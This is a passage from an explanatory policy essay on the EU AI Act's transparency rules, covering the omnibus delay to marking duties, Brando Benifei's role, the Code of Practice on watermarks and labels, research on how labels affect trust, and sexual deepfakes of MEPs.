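In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, urged the Parliament to reject the May agreement because it delayed protections and reduced the information that companies must put in the public database. EDRi did not discuss the marking date. Its broader concern was that lawmakers had reopened a law before much of it applied, which would encourage companies to try to weaken any new rule before it takes effect. Benifei had argued in 2023 that companies would comply early because the duties were coming anyway, but each postponement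 makes that expectation less reliable.

Neither side had much evidence of what a few months' delay would cost or save. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. It estimated that the amendments could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The savings Niestadt lists from weaker training duties, later high-risk rules and relief for mid-sized companies add up to €429.25 million at the top of their ranges, so the delay to marking contributed almost nothing to the estimate. The reason for the delay was the late guidance, and on that ground four months looks defensible, but the twelve that industry wanted would have been hard to justify.

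### Benifei's part in the omnibus

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led these negotiations as co-rapporteurs. According to *Brando Benifei*, an unofficial compilation of Parliament data, Benifei became a shadow rapporteur on 28 January 2026. In that role he followed the file for his political group and took part in talks on the Parliament's position. The same page lists meetings he held on the omnibus with Siemens in December 2025 and with The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance, in January. The entries give only the subject of each meeting, not what he argued for.

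On 26 March the Parliament held two recorded votes on the paragraph that contained the grace period for marking. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists members' names but not the wording of the amendments. The first amendment appears to have proposed deleting the paragraph, which would have kept the August deadline for everyone. It failed by 67 votes to 540, with 33 abstentions, and its support came mainly from the Left group, some Greens and French members of other groups. The second failed by 196 to 431, with 8 abstentions, and almost all its support came from the right. Benifei's name is not among those for, against or abstaining in either vote. The lists do not explain why, and his absence from them does not show how he voted on the package as a whole.

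His group's position does not reliably indicate his own. Seven French Socialists voted for the first amendment while most of their colleagues opposed it. In the final vote in June, 114 members of the group were in favour, 4 were against, 11 abstained and 7 did not vote, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Benifei could be in any of these four categories. His November 2025 speech does not show whether he accepted the December deadline, because he gave it before the compromise existed and a shadow rapporteur may well support a shorter delay to prevent a longer one.

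## The rules in force since August 2026 and what labels can do

The transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that deployers got no extra time. Images and recordings made with older tools before December may still circulate unmarked.

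Two documents accompany the law. The Commission's guidelines of 20 July explain whom and what Article 50 covers, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The voluntary Code of Practice of 10 June describes how to comply. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission, a company that uses its own methods instead must show that they are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them individually.

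### What the Code asks for

Independent experts wrote the Code over three rounds of consultation. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, accept that no single marking method is currently good enough for most material that can spread online. Signatories therefore have to apply both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata and needs only a watermark. Plain text shorter than 200 tokens (words or word fragments), roughly 150 words, needs no mark.

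A marked text is harder to detect when it is short, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half, and the model picks from the favoured half 60% of the time instead of 50%. A marked text of 200 tokens would contain about 120 favoured ones, a number that unmarked text reaches by chance about three times in a thousand. A marked text of 50 tokens would contain about 30, which unmarked text reaches about one time in ten, far too often for a detector to be useful. Real systems use more refined rules, but a short text still gives them little to measure.

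Signatories must also provide a free detector, and under the guidelines, marking without a means of detection does not satisfy the law. Companies may restrict detectors for plain text to verified users such as journalists, researchers, schools and regulators, because the results are less reliable. For now, somebody with a suspicious video may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by adding a public signal to each file that identifies the right detector.

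The marks are supposed to withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and being filmed off a screen. But the Code sets no numerical threshold, only a goal of low error rates as far as technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies will test their systems against internal ones, so their results will be hard to compare. The human rights organisation WITNESS, commenting on the first draft, reported that people had easily stripped watermarks from videos made with Sora, an OpenAI video generator, within days of its release. This single episode predates the final Code and does not show what share of marks survives ordinary editing.

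The Code offers deployers a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", with versions that add "generated" or "modified". Deployers may use an equivalent label instead. People must be able to notice the icon or label without clicking, for instance in the top right corner of an image. A video needs the icon at the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that viewers who join late or see only a clip are informed too. An audio deepfake normally needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start.

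The Commission's AI Office had the icons tested on users in several member states. Versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable, according to Bontcheva and colleagues, who give no figures. They also say the label is meant to inform people about the content's artificial origin, not about whether they can trust it.

### How small an edit needs a mark

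Under the European Commission's guidelines, an edit needs a mark if it materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent. Summarising a text, replacing a face or altering somebody's body shape needs a mark, but correcting grammar, removing red-eye, blurring faces or colouring a black-and-white photograph does not. The final guidelines added an exemption for AI translations of text, which Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, describes as broadening the exception. Synthetic speech in a particular person's voice still needs a mark, so a politician's speech dubbed into another language in her own voice probably needs one.

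Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. Deleting a background is exempt, but removing people or objects requires a mark if it changes what the picture means. Someone who erases an angry crowd from behind a politician has arguably done both. The provider has to decide in advance how its software will treat such cases, without knowing what the user wants to show with the picture. Marking everything is safer, although the law does not require it.

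Visible labels raise a similar problem. According to Greenberg Traurig, the draft guidelines of May 2026 required labels on deepfakes even when nobody intended to deceive. In its *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), the policy research organisation Interface adds that a picture could count as a deepfake under the draft if its subject merely resembled something that could exist. On that reading, the Alternative für Deutschland's 2024 portraits of invented supporters would need labels. Interface worried that harmless pictures would get the same notice as misleading ones and suggested "altered by AI" as one possible wording.

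### How companies have responded

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, 103 of them for the section on providers. The European Commission's list (2026) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and Mistral had stayed out of the AI Pact, so a voluntary document seems to attract more companies when it is backed by a binding duty. Benifei made much the same argument in 2023, though he hoped the mere prospect of a law would be enough. xAI and Midjourney are not on the list, but they must still comply with Article 50 for systems they offer in the EU.

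The 219 signatories of the deployers' section include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many advertising agencies. None appears to be a political party, although parties published most of the unlabelled AI images that researchers documented in the 2024 campaign.

Anthropic's decision to watermark text from its Claude models has drawn the most criticism. The company says the watermark adds no hidden characters, has no practical effect on quality and cannot be traced to a person or a chat, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). According to *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026), the watermark applies worldwide to models released after 2 August, and Anthropic also attaches provenance metadata to supported files.

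Watermarking slightly influences which words a model chooses, and some critics argued that this must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the 200-token threshold excludes. Bontcheva and Anthropic both have a stake in the answer, and Uuk's summaries of Anthropic's announcement and of the Euractiv report on the dispute include no test results.

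Mike Masnick raises a more serious objection in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them, and he fears that a watermark shows only whether someone used AI, regardless of how. People hostile to AI could then use detectors to accuse careful users of cheating. He also thinks Anthropic's approach looks broader than the law requires. That seems right for small edits, since the guidelines exempt grammar correction but text that Claude has only polished may still carry a watermark.

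The Code reduces this risk by letting companies withhold text detectors from the general public. But schools and universities are among the verified users, and many accusations of cheating would arise there. In the simplified example above, a university that checked 10,000 human-written texts of 200 tokens would wrongly flag about 30. It could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more AI text. Even a correct result would not show whether a student had asked AI to write the essay or only to correct its punctuation.

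Masnick also argues that deepfakes have not become much of a problem. The European elections of 2024 give him some support, but he overlooks fraud and sexual abuse, where a fake can do serious damage without influencing any election.

### Benifei's fake prime minister

Speaking about labels at a discussion on AI literacy in the European Parliament, Benifei said that deepfakes were becoming better tools for deception and that, because people can believe false things, "we can at least give them a transparency tool". This claim is more modest than his 2023 warning that, without rules, it would become impossible to tell truth from falsehood. The Italian news agency ANSA and Utrecht University hosted the discussion for SOLARIS, an EU-funded research project on generative AI and democracy. Economic.bg, a media partner of the project, published his remarks in an undated report, *The AI Act is the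 beginning*.

He also said that the Act could not deliver literacy by itself, that this would take further laws and money at both European and national level, and that the work was at an early stage. As Kovalchuk describes it, the Act's own literacy article requires providers and deployers to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who use AI systems on their behalf. It does not cover voters or pensioners who encounter a deepfake at home.

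In Economic.bg's paraphrase, Benifei gave the example of a video in which a foreign minister or prime minister encourages people to buy cryptocurrency. He suggested that the transparency rules would at least let citizens know that such a video was probably fake.

Suppose a fraudster makes this video with a commercial generator. The company that provides the generator has to mark both the pictures and the sound if it offers the system in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. The fraudster is the deployer and has to add a visible label. The exemption for private use would not cover him if he regularly earns money this way, because the European Commission counts such activity as professional. A single attempt is less clear-cut, though it would be odd to call it "purely personal". The rules still apply if he operates from outside the EU, as long as he posts the video on the open internet and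 can foresee that Europeans will watch it.

The fraudster will leave off the label because it would ruin the fraud. A platform might still expose him by looking for the mark and warning users. But platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers, and the guidelines only encourage them to preserve marks and help users detect AI content. The largest platforms have a separate duty under the DSA to reduce risks such as disinformation, and the marks can help them do so. Viewers could also upload the video to a detector, but people suspicious enough to do that are the least likely to fall for the fraud.

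The fraudster can also try to remove the mark. Under the Code, signatories' terms of use must forbid intentional tampering with metadata, and signatories must not offer tools for circumventing marks. These measures may stop a careless user or a legitimate business, but someone already committing fraud is unlikely to follow terms of use.

He could instead run a free model without a watermark on his own computer. Complete AI systems under open-source licences must comply with Article 50, but a bare model or other component does not have to. If the fraudster builds a working system from such a model, he may legally become its provider and have to mark its output as well as label it. Kovalchuk argues that in practice the Act can hardly reach a malicious person who runs a modified open-weight model on private equipment. For this reason, WITNESS wanted developers to build marking into open-weight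 models during training. The final Code only encourages model providers to watermark at the model level.

Without the mark, the fake looks just like a genuine recording to viewers. If honest advertisers and broadcasters consistently label their deepfakes, some people may start to take a missing label as a sign of authenticity, which would help the fraudster. Anthropic warns that a missing watermark does not prove that content was made without AI. It is also risky to assume that labelled content is false, since a labelled AI dubbing may reproduce a genuine speech.

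The viewer in Benifei's example would be protected by knowing that prime ministers rarely give investment tips and that fraudsters often use famous people's faces, neither of which requires a label. His example is therefore a better argument for the education he wanted governments to fund than for the transparency tool.

### What labels do to belief and trust

Some research suggests that labels might not protect people even if everybody used them. Interface cites a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus* by Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. It also cites Weikmann and colleagues (2025), who studied AI-generated visual disinformation and found that none of the corrective formats they examined effectively reduced its perceived credibility or people's agreement with its false claims. These findings support caution about labels,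 but Interface doesn't report sample sizes or effect sizes, so its account can't be used to estimate how little labels do.

Labels can change how people judge content. In *Understanding AI transparency*, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) reviewed research for the expert group advising the AI Office on disclosure. They found that a general "AI-generated" label often leads people to assume that AI produced the whole work, even when a person wrote most of it. Labels did not significantly reduce people's enjoyment of light entertainment such as funny videos, but they tended to make news and political content seem less credible and lower in quality, whether or not the information was good.

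Some studies found that labels lowered credibility, and others found that they did not protect readers from persuasion. These findings are compatible, because a reader can find a message less credible and still move towards its conclusion. The studies also used different materials, and an effect on news articles may not carry over to fake videos.

If both findings hold, a small organisation that labels an accurate AI-written report loses credibility, while a propagandist who labels a misleading one may still persuade people. Publishers would also have a reason to use the exception for human-reviewed text, which needs no label. That may be good if the review is thorough, but a hurried editor could treat it as a formality.

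Helberger and colleagues recommend telling people more, including how AI was used and what editorial standards apply. The EU icon does some of this by distinguishing "generated" from "modified" content. WITNESS, which supports marking, also wanted information about the "recipe" of human and AI contributions instead of a choice between the two. More detail may correct some false impressions, but few people will read it while scrolling through videos.

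Interface concludes that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient for trust in AI systems, which seems fair. An honest label can help a viewer who wants to know whether a recording is synthetic, whatever its effect on the average reader's opinions, but it doesn't show whether the message is true.

### Sexual deepfakes

Most of the harm from sexual deepfakes does not depend on viewers being fooled. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic video is humiliated and loses control over her own image even if every viewer knows it is fake. A label does not make such material lawful either. The European Commission's guidelines state that labelling should not affect whether content is judged illegal.

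The draft guidelines on the exemption for private use said that criminal activities should not count as purely personal. Interface asked the Commission to confirm expressly that this covered non-consensual sexual deepfakes, including those shared in private chats. In the final guidelines, the section on personal use omits the sentence about crime and lists deepfakes that individuals spread on social media among its examples of exempt use. The section says that other laws still apply, so the omission does not legalise abuse, but it weakens the case for using the labelling duty against abuse.

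Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) investigated how this abuse affects Benifei's colleagues in *Targeted and Ignored*. Between 26 and 30 September, they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive photographs. Fifty members appeared in the results, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The affected members came from groups across the political spectrum, including Benifei's.

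The total of 50 covers several kinds of exposure, some of which overlap:

- For 8 members, all women, the researchers found manipulated sexual imagery that was still online.
- For 22, a website showed a portrait or biography beside a link to an AI tool for making such images.
- For 11, there was a named page, raw material or a request in a forum.
- For 37, search results remained although the content was no longer findable and in some cases may never have existed.
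- For 26, search results remained after authorities had removed the website.

The audit therefore did not find live deepfake pornography of one in six women members, though it could have missed material in private groups or on pages that Google had not indexed. The 8 confirmed cases are serious in themselves, and the 22 pages with links to AI tools show that producing more would take little effort.

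The AI omnibus ban on "nudifier" systems intervenes earlier than labelling does, because it targets the tools for making sexual images of people instead of requiring a label on the images. Shultz and colleagues, who in October still described the omnibus rules as upcoming, want the ban fully enforced. They also want the rules to cover sites that direct visitors to these tools and the misuse of open-weight models. Enforcement will be difficult because many of the sites are small, anonymously run and based outside the EU.

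Faster removal would help with images that already exist. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to take down non-consensual intimate deepfakes within 48 hours, according to the audit, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. Victims usually have to find and report the material themselves, and search results can remain after a website is gone. The researchers want search engines to remove all results for a domain once authorities have seized it, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check who their customers are.
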